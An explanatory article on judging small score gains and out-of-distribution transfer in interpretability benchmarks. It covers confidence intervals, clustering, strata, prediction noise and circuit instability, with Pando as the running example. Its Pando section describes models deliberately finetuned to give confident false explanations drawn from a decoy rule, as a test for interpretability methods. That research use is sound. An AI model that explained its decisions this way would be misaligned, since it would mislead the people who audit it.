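# Judging small accuracy gains and out-of-distribution transfer in interpretability benchmarks

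## What interpretability benchmarks measure and why small gains are disputed

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers, called activations, come without labels, so nobody can read directly from them why a language model answered "yes". An interpretability method works on these activations, or on the connections between the parts that produce them, to produce something usable, such as a ranking of the words in the prompt by their influence on the answer, a map of the components that matter for a task, or a detector for some property of the input. An interpretability benchmark is a fixed set of models, tasks and scoring rules for comparing such methods.

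In many of these comparisons, the methods differ by only one or two percentage points (a rise from 80% to 82% is two points). A gap that small can come from a better method, a lucky draw of test cases, or trying many versions and keeping the best one. Even a real gap on one set of models may disappear on another.

### What the score counts

Accuracy usually means the share of answers that are right, but only some benchmarks use the word that way. One is *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), which gives a method's output to a predictor and measures how often the predictor then correctly guesses a model's yes-or-no decisions.

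Other benchmarks score a method on finding the right part of the network. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up two contests of this sort. In one, the method proposes a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components and connections that should suffice for a task such as working out who received the apple in a sentence about Mary and John. The scorers overwrite everything outside the circuit with the values those parts would take on a contrasting input, then measure how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. If m is that preference, the faithfulness of circuit C in the full model N is

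f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where ∅ is the model with every component overwritten. A value of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, then combines f over many circuit sizes. One summary is the area under the curve of f (higher is better); another is the area between that curve and 1 (0 is best).

MIB's other contest tests how well a method finds where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carried one in addition. For example, 17 + 25 needs a carry, and 30 + 47 does not. Researchers run the model on the first sum but overwrite the proposed feature with its value from the second. If the feature holds the carry, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

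Mueller and colleagues report their main scores without uncertainty intervals. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) ran an open competition on the same benchmark, and their report, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, also omits intervals for its main scores. Small leads are therefore hard to interpret. On multiple-choice questions with the model Qwen-2.5, the best competition entry scored 0.04 on the distance measure (lower is better), against 0.05 for the best older method. Another older method scored 0.14 on the same task and model in the original table but 0.08 in the competition's, a shift six times the winner's lead. The cause of that shift is unclear, though the multiple-choice test sets hold only 50 questions each.

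Circuits also vary with the data used to find them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) resampled the input data 100 times with replacement and reran circuit discovery each time. Averaged over their models and tasks, two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections found in either.

The third case is probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a model's activations to detect some property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets by AUC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" example than to a randomly chosen "no" example. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*,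 Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built a detector of cyber-attack requests for a product with many innocent users, so they used a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. A one-point gain on that measure means something very different from a one-point gain in Pando.

### How Pando works

Pando is the running example from here on because its design is unusually clean and the paper reports intervals. A method may look good only because the model would have revealed the answer if asked, so Zhong and colleagues control what the model can say about itself.

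They start from a scenario, which is one decision setting with its own fields and wording. The three scenarios are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, and whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each has ten named fields, of which five take one of two values (for example, the car is a Toyota or a BMW) and five are numbers (for example, the price runs from $5,000 to $100,000).

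For each model, they draw a random decision tree of depth 1 to 4. A depth-1 tree tests one field. For example, it might answer yes if the car gets at most 32 miles per gallon and no otherwise. A depth-3 tree tests the same three fields on every path to an answer, but the thresholds can differ between branches. They then finetune Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model with about two billion parameters, on 100,000 examples of the tree's rule. If the model doesn't exceed 95% accuracy on a validation set, they discard it and train another. Each model they keep is a model organism, meaning a model trained to have a known property so that researchers can compare how well different methods recover it.

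There are three training setups. In the "no explanation" setup, the model is trained only on inputs and decisions. In the "faithful" setup, it also learns to give the true reason after each decision. In the "unfaithful" setup, it learns to decide by the real rule but to give a confident reason drawn from a decoy rule that shares no fields with the real one. There are 20 models for each combination of four depths, three scenarios and three setups, which makes 720 models in total and 240 per setup.

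The test on each model runs as follows.

1. Zhong and colleagues draw 100 inputs on which the model follows its rule, and pick 10 at random to reveal along with the model's answers.
2. They run an interpretability method on those 10 inputs.
3. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reads the 10 labelled examples and the method's output, and writes down its best guess at the rule.
4. A second model, GPT-4.1, applies the guessed rule to the other 90 inputs. Accuracy is the share of those on which it matches the finetuned model.

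Every method gets the same 10 queries on the same models, and the prompts to GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1 differ only in the method's output. The black-box baseline is the same pipeline with that output left blank, so it uses the model's inputs and outputs but no information about its internals.

The two most important methods here score how strongly each field drives the model's decision. The plain gradient method subtracts the model's "no" score from its "yes" score, computes how sensitive that difference is to a small change in each input word, and adds up the results over the words in each field. RelP (relevance patching) is similar but modifies the rules for passing the signal back through the network.

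Accuracy has a weakness as a measure of all this. GPT-5.1 can learn from a method exactly which fields matter and still guess the thresholds wrong. Zhong and colleagues therefore report a second metric, field F1, which ignores thresholds and compares the fields named in the guessed rule with the fields the model really uses. Precision is the share of named fields that are correct, recall is the share of correct fields that the rule names, and

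F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

In one of the paper's examples, the true rule depends on colour, horsepower and drivetrain, but the guessed rule mentions only colour and drivetrain. The guess has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8, and it correctly predicted 75% of the held-out decisions.

### The statistical terms

Suppose a benchmark had only five models, and two methods A and B scored as follows. The numbers are invented.

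| Model | A (%) | B (%) | B − A (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 98 | 2 |
| 2 | 88 | 90 | 2 |
| 3 | 71 | 74 | 3 |
| 4 | 62 | 63 | 1 |
| 5 | 58 | 60 | 2 |
| Mean | 75 | 77 | 2 |

The five models matter here as a sample of all the models that could have been trained for the benchmark, and a different five would have given different means. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to this sampling. For a mean, it equals the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of scores. A's scores have a standard deviation of about 16.5, so the standard error of its mean is 16.5/√5, or 7.4 points.

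A 90% confidence interval for a mean of five observations extends 2.13 standard errors on either side, which gives 75 ± 15.7 for A and 77 ± 15.8 for B. If the study were repeated many times, about 90% of the intervals built this way would contain the true mean.

Those two intervals overlap almost entirely, yet B scored higher than A on every model. The last column shows the paired differences, which are the differences between the two methods' scores on the same model. They barely vary, because a hard model lowers both methods' scores and subtracting cancels that shared effect. Their mean is 2, with a 90% interval of 2 ± 0.7.

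That interval excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant at the 10% level. If the methods were equally good on average, a gap at least this large would occur less than one time in ten (here, much less). Statistical significance does not measure how important the difference is.

Held-out test data are data that were not used to build or choose the method, though they may be of the same kind as the data that were. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ in a stated and systematic way from the data used to develop the method. If researchers tune a method on car-buying models, new car-buying models are held-out, while models that judge films are both held-out and OOD.

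### Pando's results and the claim at issue

The table gives mean accuracy in each setup, and field F1 in the no-explanation setup, with 90% intervals over 240 models.

| Method | What it adds to the ten labelled examples | Accuracy, no explanation | Accuracy, faithful | Accuracy, unfaithful | Field F1, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | influence score for each field | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 | 78.4 ± 2.7 |
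| Gradient | influence score for each field | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 | 73.6 ± 3.1 |
| Tree vote | nothing; a program polls random trees that fit the examples | 77.1 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 2.2 | 78.5 ± 2.1 | 68.0 ± 3.1 |
| Prefill | the model's own words after "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 | 65.7 ± 3.8 |
| Black-box baseline | nothing | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 61.6 ± 3.9 |
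| SAE-based | descriptions of influential internal features | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 | 63.2 ± 3.8 |
| Logit lens | the model's provisional next-word guesses at each layer | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 | 62.1 ± 4.0 |
| Residual-token similarity | words closest to the activations at each layer | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 73.5 ± 2.3 | 75.1 ± 2.3 | 62.4 ± 3.9 |
| Circuit tracing | a graph of features from prompt to answer | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 60.2 ± 4.0 |
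| Nearest neighbour | nothing; a program copies the answer of the most similar example | 65.1 ± 1.3 | 64.7 ± 1.3 | 66.0 ± 1.3 | not reported |

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that represents a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that people can understand what each feature means.

When the model's own explanation is truthful, asking for it works best. When the model gives no explanation or a false one, RelP leads the methods that examine the model's internals, followed by plain gradients. The other methods score within about a point of a baseline that leaves the extra output blank, with circuit tracing slightly below it. In the no-explanation setup, RelP leads the baseline by 4.7 points in accuracy and 16.8 in field F1, although both metrics score the same guessed rules from the same models. Subtracting the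 published means gives an accuracy lead of 2.2 points at depth 1, about 6.5 at depths 2 and 3, and 3.6 at depth 4, where even RelP reaches only 60.8%.

The tree vote uses no information from inside the model, yet it beats the baseline by 2.1 points in the no-explanation setup and is within 0.2 points of RelP in the unfaithful setup. It has an unfair advantage, since its programmers built in the fact that the rule is a tree. Still, the ten examples evidently contain more information about the rule than GPT-5.1 extracts unaided, so a method could raise accuracy partly by steering GPT-5.1 towards a rule that can be inferred from the examples alone.

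This complicates a theorem in the paper, in which Zhong and colleagues prove that a tool's output W can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)). Y is the model's answer on a new input X, D is the set of labelled examples, V is any explanation the model offers, and I is the information W carries about Y beyond what D, V and X supply. If W carries none, the best achievable gain is zero. However, the theorem applies to ideal predictors, while the measured gains are those of GPT-5.1.

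Zhong and colleagues used an AI coding agent to improve on these methods. The agent produced 78 variants, all developed on no-explanation car-buying models. The best variant was one to two points more accurate than RelP, a gain they describe as "largely within CI overlap" (CI is confidence interval), and its gains in field F1 were somewhat larger. They add that "these improvements transfer to out-of-distribution scenarios", meaning the film and policy models.

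When both methods run on the same models with the same queries, as in the invented example, overlap between their separate intervals may be a poor guide to whether they differ, though it can also be read as showing no gain. Going further requires separating three questions that the phrase "a small gain that transfers" combines: whether the gain is real, whether it is large enough to matter, and whether it carries over to situations on which nobody developed the method.

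A gain is real if the winner would still do better on average across all the models the benchmark could have drawn and across repeated runs. Two of the best probe designs tested by Kramár and colleagues had weighted test errors of 2.64% and 2.53%. When they resampled their training runs, the design with the higher error won 51% of the time, about what chance would give. Both designs clearly improved on the simplest linear probe, which had an error of 6.18% and lost to them in every resample.

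Whether a gain matters is a separate question from whether it is real, and more data can't settle it. Pando has 90 held-out inputs per model, so one percentage point of accuracy is 0.9 extra correct predictions per model. A very large study could establish a gain a tenth that size, but an auditor would have no reason to switch methods because of it. Conversely, a small study can find a gap that would matter a great deal if it were real.

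Transfer depends on the other two answers. If nobody can tell whether the gain exists on car-buying models, it is unclear what it would mean for it to transfer to film models. The question makes more sense when the original gain is beyond doubt, but the gain may still shrink on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes for harmful requests with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. On XSTest, the prompt set used for training, the probes led by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUC across four model families and scored higher in all eight splits of the data. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote using a different method, both kinds of classifier did worse, and the probes lost more. The probes' lead stayed at 0.20 in one family but fell to 0.03 in another.

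## Finding out what a reported interval covers

To tell whether a gain is real, a reader has to know how far chance alone could have moved the scores. The number after a ± sign should show this, but it may represent a standard error or a 90% or 95% confidence interval. Its size also depends on what the researchers counted as one observation and which kinds of variation they left out. A reader can check these three things in order, from easiest to hardest.

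### Standard error or interval, and at what level

Zhong and colleagues state their formula, which settles the first two checks for Pando. Each ± in their tables is a 90% interval,

mean ± t* · s/√n,

where n is the number of models, s is the standard deviation of the models' scores, and t* is a multiplier from Student's t distribution. The multiplier is large for small samples (2.13 for the five invented models above) and falls towards 1.645 as n grows. With 240 models it is 1.65, so RelP's 79.7 ± 2.1 implies a standard error of about 1.3 points.

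In large samples, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate, and a 95% interval extends 1.96. Multiplying a 90% interval's half-width by 1.96/1.645, or about 1.19, therefore converts it to 95%. RelP's ±2.1 becomes ±2.5.

Confusing an interval with a standard error is a more serious mistake. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends printing the standard error in parentheses under each score, as is common in other sciences. A reader who mistook Pando's ±2.1 for a standard error would calculate a 95% interval of ±4.1 and might dismiss differences that the data support. Mistaking a standard error for a 95% interval makes results look too precise, because a range of one standard error on either side of the estimate covers the true value only about 68% of the time.

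The main argument for 95% intervals is that they are the convention, so readers can compare papers without converting. They also miss the true value less often. Zhong and colleagues report 30 accuracy intervals, one for each of ten methods in three setups, pooled over the four tree depths. About three of these should miss their true values at the 90% level, against one or two at 95%. The argument for 90% is that the interval leaves 5% on each side, so its lower end alone is a 95% bound. That suits a question with only one interesting direction, such as whether a tool beats doing nothing. Researchers also use a 90% interval for an equivalence test at the usual 5% level, which checks whether a difference lies within a margin too small to matter.

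### What counts as one observation

Pando's n is 240 because Zhong and colleagues count each model once, rather than each prediction. RelP's average is taken over 90 predictions for each of 240 models, or 21,600 in all. If the predictions were independent, the standard error would be √(0.797 × 0.203 / 21,600), or 0.27 points, and the 90% interval would be ±0.45 points, a little over a fifth as wide as the published one.

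But they aren't independent. All 90 predictions about a model come from the same guessed rule, and if GPT-5.1 has missed the field that matters, many of them go wrong together. The predictions about one model form a cluster, a group of observations that resemble one another and so carry less information than independent ones. Miller's correction for this is

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ),

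where SE is the ordinary standard error over n items, s_ic is the score on item i in cluster c, and s̄ is the overall mean. The sum runs over all pairs of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the mean, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains.

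Miller used Anthropic's models to measure the effect on three test sets. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM includes each maths question in ten languages. The last column of the table is calculated by dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio.

| Test set | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) | Ratio | Equivalent independent questions |
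|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

DROP has nearly three times as many questions as RACE-H, yet it says about a third as much about a model's average score.

When all clusters are the same size, Miller's formula is equivalent, apart from a negligible correction, to averaging the scores within each cluster and treating those averages as the data. Zhong and colleagues do this, so their interval already accounts for items being nested in models. The ±2.1 interval implies that the 21,600 predictions carry about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

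RelP's scores have a standard deviation of about 20 points across models. If the 90 inputs are independent draws, chance differences in which inputs were drawn account for at most 5% of the variance in those scores. Testing each model on 900 inputs would therefore narrow the interval by only about 2%, while training four times as many models would halve it.

The right cluster isn't always obvious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tests two traits with 30 questions each, and each question has six paraphrases. A model tends to answer all six alike, so Kaplan uses the question as the unit of analysis, which makes n 30 per trait rather than 180.

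The effect of clustering depends on how alike the items in a cluster are. If ρ is the share of variance between clusters and each cluster has m items, clustering multiplies the variance of the mean by roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a ρ of about 0.74 for GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems built from templates. The typical value was only 0.03 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories. Pando's published interval implies a ρ of about 0.23 for predictions within a model.

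Qiu then repeatedly drew sets of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates, with ten problems each. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the templates were equally wide in both cases, and the share that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

Clustered methods can't fully fix this when there are very few clusters. Qiu tried a cluster bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters. Its 95% intervals covered the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two code repositories, and never with one.

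This is a problem at the next level up in Pando, where models are grouped into three scenarios. Without explanations, RelP averages 80.6% on car models, 77.0% on film models and 81.4% on policy models, each with an interval of about ±3.5. The three means differ by about as much as we would expect by chance from drawing 80 models per scenario, so there is no clear sign of clustering by scenario, but three scenarios are far too few to rule it out. Whether scenarios should be the unit of analysis depends on whether the claim is about these three or about decision settings in general.

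### Planned differences between tree depths

Ignoring clusters makes an interval too narrow. Pando's pooled interval is too wide instead, because it includes variation built into the design as if it were random.

RelP's accuracy without explanations is 96.6 ± 1.5 at depth 1, 90.4 ± 3.4 at depth 2, 70.9 ± 3.3 at depth 3 and 60.8 ± 2.3 at depth 4. The published ±2.1 comes from pooling all 240 scores, so the standard deviation behind it includes the large gaps between depths. But Zhong and colleagues trained exactly 60 of these models at each depth, and anyone repeating the study would do the same, so those gaps wouldn't make the average vary from one repeat to the next.

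Statisticians call such fixed groups strata, and they compute the uncertainty within each stratum before combining. The overall mean is the sum of four independent depth means divided by 4, so the half-widths combine as

¼ · √(1.5² + 3.4² + 3.3² + 2.3²) = 5.48/4 ≈ 1.4.

This calculation from the published table assumes that the models are independent and that the quantity of interest is the equally weighted average of the four depths. It can use half-widths in place of standard errors because all four half-widths are the same multiple of their standard errors. The result is ±1.4 at 90%, or ±1.6 at 95%. The same calculation narrows the black-box baseline's interval from ±2.3 to ±1.7.

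The improvement is large, since depth accounts for a little over half of the variance in RelP's scores and the pooled formula would need around 550 models to reach ±1.4. Qiu saw the same effect in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. Ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed the same, so in the second case they were wider than necessary.

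The wider interval would be appropriate if depth were itself random, for example if someone wanted to predict RelP's average on 240 new models whose depths came from a lottery. Nobody has claimed anything like that about Pando. (Paired differences remove the effect of depth by another route.)

### When there are few observations

All the intervals so far rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). Under this theorem, the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed, even if the individual scores are not. Miller considers the CLT sufficient for any evaluation with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, agree that it is sufficient for thousands of questions but argue that it fails below a few hundred.

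Their evidence comes from a simulation in which they drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each one, generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. Ordinary bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. When the simulated questions came in clusters, Miller's clustered formula also failed in small samples, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters reached the right coverage.

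For independent right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two simple replacements. One is the Wilson interval,

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ),

where p is the observed accuracy and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The other is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. After k right answers out of n, the accuracy has a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and the interval is the middle 95% of it.

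MIB's multiple-choice test sets have 50 questions each. Suppose a method finds a feature, and swapping that feature gives the predicted answer on 48 of the 50. The three 95% intervals for the method's accuracy are as follows.

| Interval | 48 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 90.6% to 101.4% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 86.5% to 98.9% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 86.5% to 98.8% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

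The CLT interval includes accuracies above 100%, and its lower end is four points too high, judged by the other two intervals. With a perfect score, it has zero width, even though 50 correct answers can't prove that the method never fails.

The simulation favours the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that those intervals use as a prior. When they drew the accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally covered the true value at least as often as the CLT intervals did. The alternatives are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples, so there is little reason to use the CLT for a single proportion from 50 questions.

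The normal approximation is probably fine for Pando's pooled averages over 240 models. It is less reliable in the easy cells of 60 models, where most scores are close to the ceiling. For example, RelP's field F1 at depth 1 is 98.6 ± 1.7, so the interval extends to 100.3%, above the maximum possible score. The Wilson formula can't correct this because it assumes each result is either right or wrong, and each model's F1 is a fraction.

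### Data noise and prediction noise

An interval can have the right unit and the right formula and still omit a whole kind of variation. Ask a language model the same question twice and it may answer differently. To separate this from differences between questions, Miller writes the score on an item as s = x + ε, where x is the average score the model would get on that item over many attempts and ε is the deviation of this particular attempt. By the law of total variance,

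variance of the mean = ( Var(x) + E[σ²] ) / n,

where σ² is the variance of ε for a given item and E[σ²] is its average over items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise, the variation that comes from which items researchers happened to sample. The second part is prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers or runs on the same item.

Sampling more answers per question reduces only the second part, E[σ²]. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6. Averaging four answers per question then halves the total variance, and no number of answers can reduce the original total by more than two-thirds.

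Setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, so that it always gives its most likely answer, does not reliably reduce the total variance. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, the model now always gets a question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always gets it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This removes the prediction noise but triples Var(x) to 1/4, which equals the original total variance.

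In Pando, the items are the finetuned models. Randomness in GPT-5.1's guesses adds to the spread of scores across models, so the published intervals include both kinds of noise. One other interval in the paper apparently doesn't. Zhong and colleagues report that the final variant from their AI coding agent scores 83.4% ± 0.5% on a set of 40 models, but they don't say what the ± represents. In their main results, the same variant scores 82.7 ± 3.3 on about 80 car-buying models. If scores vary equally in both sets, the interval for 40 models should be about ±4.7, roughly nine times the reported one. The ±0.5 would make sense as the variation between repeated runs on the same 40 models, which includes only prediction noise.

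Researchers disagree about whether that is a mistake. On one view, a benchmark is a fixed list of questions, so only the model's own randomness can change its score. Wang reports that the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, compute their intervals this way, and calls the method incorrect. Most people use a benchmark to learn about an ability, and another equally good set of questions would have given a different score. Miller also assumes that the questions are a random draw from a much larger unseen population.

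In Wang's example, two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and each model always gives the same answer when a question is repeated. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, but its lead is very weak evidence that it would be better on others, because A's score would vary by about five from one set of 100 questions to the next.

So the two sides are estimating different things. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, notes that guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats accuracy on the benchmark and accuracy on the wider population as separate quantities. A formula from survey statistics connects them. If researchers sample t of the T clusters they want to draw conclusions about, the variance from sampling is multiplied by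 1 − t/T. When they test the whole benchmark and care only about that benchmark, t equals T and this variance is zero. When the benchmark is a tiny part of the population they care about, the factor is close to 1 and nearly all the variance remains.

Wang accepts that prediction noise is enough in some cases, such as a driving theory test with published questions or an attempt on a famous open problem. Pando's intervals, however, should include data noise, because its decision trees are random and matter only as a sample of rules a model might follow. When an auditor has a single model to examine, that model isn't a sample of anything, and the variation comes from the choice of inputs and the method's own randomness. Probe studies can have a similar problem to Terminal-Bench, since error bars over several training seeds on one fixed test set also leave out data noise.

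### Circuits that change with the data and settings

For circuits, researchers also choose whether to measure uncertainty about the circuit's score or about the circuit itself. An interval for the score of one finished circuit doesn't show whether the same procedure would find that circuit again.

Méloux and colleagues traced the instability to variation in connections' effects across inputs. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, they measured each connection's exact effect on each input and found that its standard deviation across inputs was typically about half its mean. Scores from edge attribution patching (EAP), a popular fast approximation, were noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean. Because a circuit keeps only the connections with the top average scores over a finite dataset, small fluctuations in those averages lead to different circuits.

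Resampling the data with replacement gave the 56% average overlap mentioned earlier. Overlap was higher with new datasets generated from the same source (79%) and with paraphrased prompts (80%). This is odd if the 56% measures ordinary sampling variation, since new datasets also vary by chance. The 79% may be a better guide to what another team would find if it repeated the study.

Changing the settings had a much larger effect. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, two versions of the same method differed only in how they averaged the scores and what they substituted for the removed parts. They produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections with only three in common, an overlap of 8.6%. An interval computed by resampling data under one choice of settings would not show this difference. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest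 calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 80% over at least 100 resamples.

How much low overlap matters depends on the claim. Those two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, 19% and 20% of the time. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using common or rare words as inputs and repeating each extraction three times. The circuits differed in structure even between repeats. Yet circuits found on rare words also worked on common ones and vice versa, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The test did distinguish two separate mechanisms that small models used on a synthetic task. However, it could have missed advantages below 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending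 on the model, which is about the size of the gains disputed in benchmarks.

A claim that a method finds working circuits can therefore hold even when the circuits' structure varies a lot, provided the researchers rerun discovery on each resample and report the spread of the resulting scores, but such variation would undermine a claim that particular connections carry out the task. To support the second kind of claim, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete examples at random many times, rerun discovery on what remains, and keep only the components that appear consistently. They prove that, with high confidence, the resulting circuit stays the same under a limited number of insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. On language tasks, their circuits had up to 80% fewer connections than the originals, with equal or better accuracy. However, the guarantee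 covers changes to only a few examples, not a fresh dataset or different settings.

### Judges and prompts

Many evaluations also depend on a second language model, either as a judge that grades answers or, in Pando, as a reader that turns a method's output into a rule. The choice of that model and the wording of its prompt affect all the scores at once, so the spread between items doesn't reflect them. Messing treats each of these choices as a further source of variance. In simplified form,

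variance of the mean ≈ σ²(items)/N + σ²(prompts)/V + σ²(judges)/M,

for N items, V prompt wordings and M judges. With one prompt and one judge, the last two terms stay the same however many items there are. Suppose the choice of prompt moved Pando's scores with a standard deviation of one point. RelP's standard error would rise from 1.3 to 1.6, and training a hundred times as many models could never bring it below 1.

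Kaplan cites Messing as finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The current version of Messing's paper reports a larger gap in two applications, one on the safety of chatbot answers and one on political ideology. Ordinary standard errors in these applications were 53 to 70% smaller than corrected ones, so the corrected errors were 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. Neither percentage range is an estimate for evaluations in general.

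It wouldn't carry over because the main sources of variance differ between evaluations. In the safety application, three AI judges graded 141 answers, and differences between the judges' average ratings made up 44% of the variance of the final score. Disagreements about particular answers added another 17%, and prompt wording on its own added less than 0.5%. Messing also analysed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that has an answer key and so needs no judge. There, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and all the prompt terms together accounted for under 3%.

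The dispute about fixed test sets also applies to judges. Messing's corrected interval allows for judges other than the ones used. It is too wide for someone who cares only about a particular panel's ratings. In Messing's simulations of that case, nominal 95% intervals covered the truth 99 to 100% of the time.

Pando has a ground truth for each prediction, so it needs no judge, but all its results except those of the tree vote and nearest neighbour depend on GPT-5.1 and one set of prompts. If GPT-5.1 is good or bad at guessing rules in general, that shifts the scores of all the methods that use it together and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. But if it is better at reading, for example, RelP's scores than descriptions of SAE features, part of the difference between those methods comes from GPT-5.1, and no interval in the paper covers that.

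Zhong and colleagues varied one other shared choice, the text format of the training data. RelP's accuracy on car-buying models without explanations was 80.7% with the varied sentences of the main study, 76.4% with a single fixed sentence format and 76.8% with plain lists of fields and values. Each figure comes from about 80 separately trained models. If their scores vary as much as those in the main study, the standard error of the difference between two formats is about 3.2 points, so the largest gap, 4.3 points, could easily be chance.

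## What overlapping confidence intervals can and cannot show

Readers who have only a table of scores usually compare two methods by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. In Pando's no-explanation setup, RelP's 90% interval runs from 77.6% to 81.8%, and the black-box baseline's runs from 72.7% to 77.3%. These intervals don't overlap, which is enough to conclude that RelP's lead is statistically significant. The plain gradient method's interval, from 75.7% to 80.1%, overlaps both, but this doesn't show whether the method differs from either.

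### Why the check works in only one direction

Suppose methods A and B have standard errors SE_A and SE_B, and each interval extends z standard errors on either side of its mean. The intervals are separate when the gap between the means is larger than

z · (SE_A + SE_B).

A significance test uses the standard error of the gap itself. The difference is significant when the gap is larger than z · SE_diff, where

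SE_diff = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B).

Here ρ is the correlation between the two means. It is zero when researchers test the methods on separate random samples, and positive when they test both on the same models and the models that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other.

SE_diff² is SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ · SE_A · SE_B, and the square of SE_A + SE_B is the same except that 2 replaces −2ρ. Since −2ρ can't exceed 2, SE_diff is never larger than SE_A + SE_B. Any gap that separates the intervals is therefore significant at the matching level, which is 10% for 90% intervals and 5% for 95% intervals. A smaller gap may or may not be significant. Armstrong and Poirier (2025) show in the supplement to *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals* that separated intervals and a significant difference are equivalent criteria only when ρ is −1, meaning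 that chance always moves the two scores in opposite directions.

If the intervals for A and B don't overlap, A's lead is too large to explain even if chance raised A's score and lowered B's by the full margin. Both shifts rarely happen together when the errors are independent, and even more rarely when they are positively correlated.

Ryan and Leadbetter (2002), in *On The Misuse Of Confidence Intervals For Two Means*, give an example from a survey of Texas schoolchildren about bicycle helmets. About 67% of the younger pupils agreed that children should wear them, against 42% of the older ones. The 95% intervals overlapped slightly, since one began at 59.0% and the other ended at 59.3%. But the gap was 25.3 points with a standard error of 9.8, which gives a p-value of 0.0099. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the two groups were really the same.)

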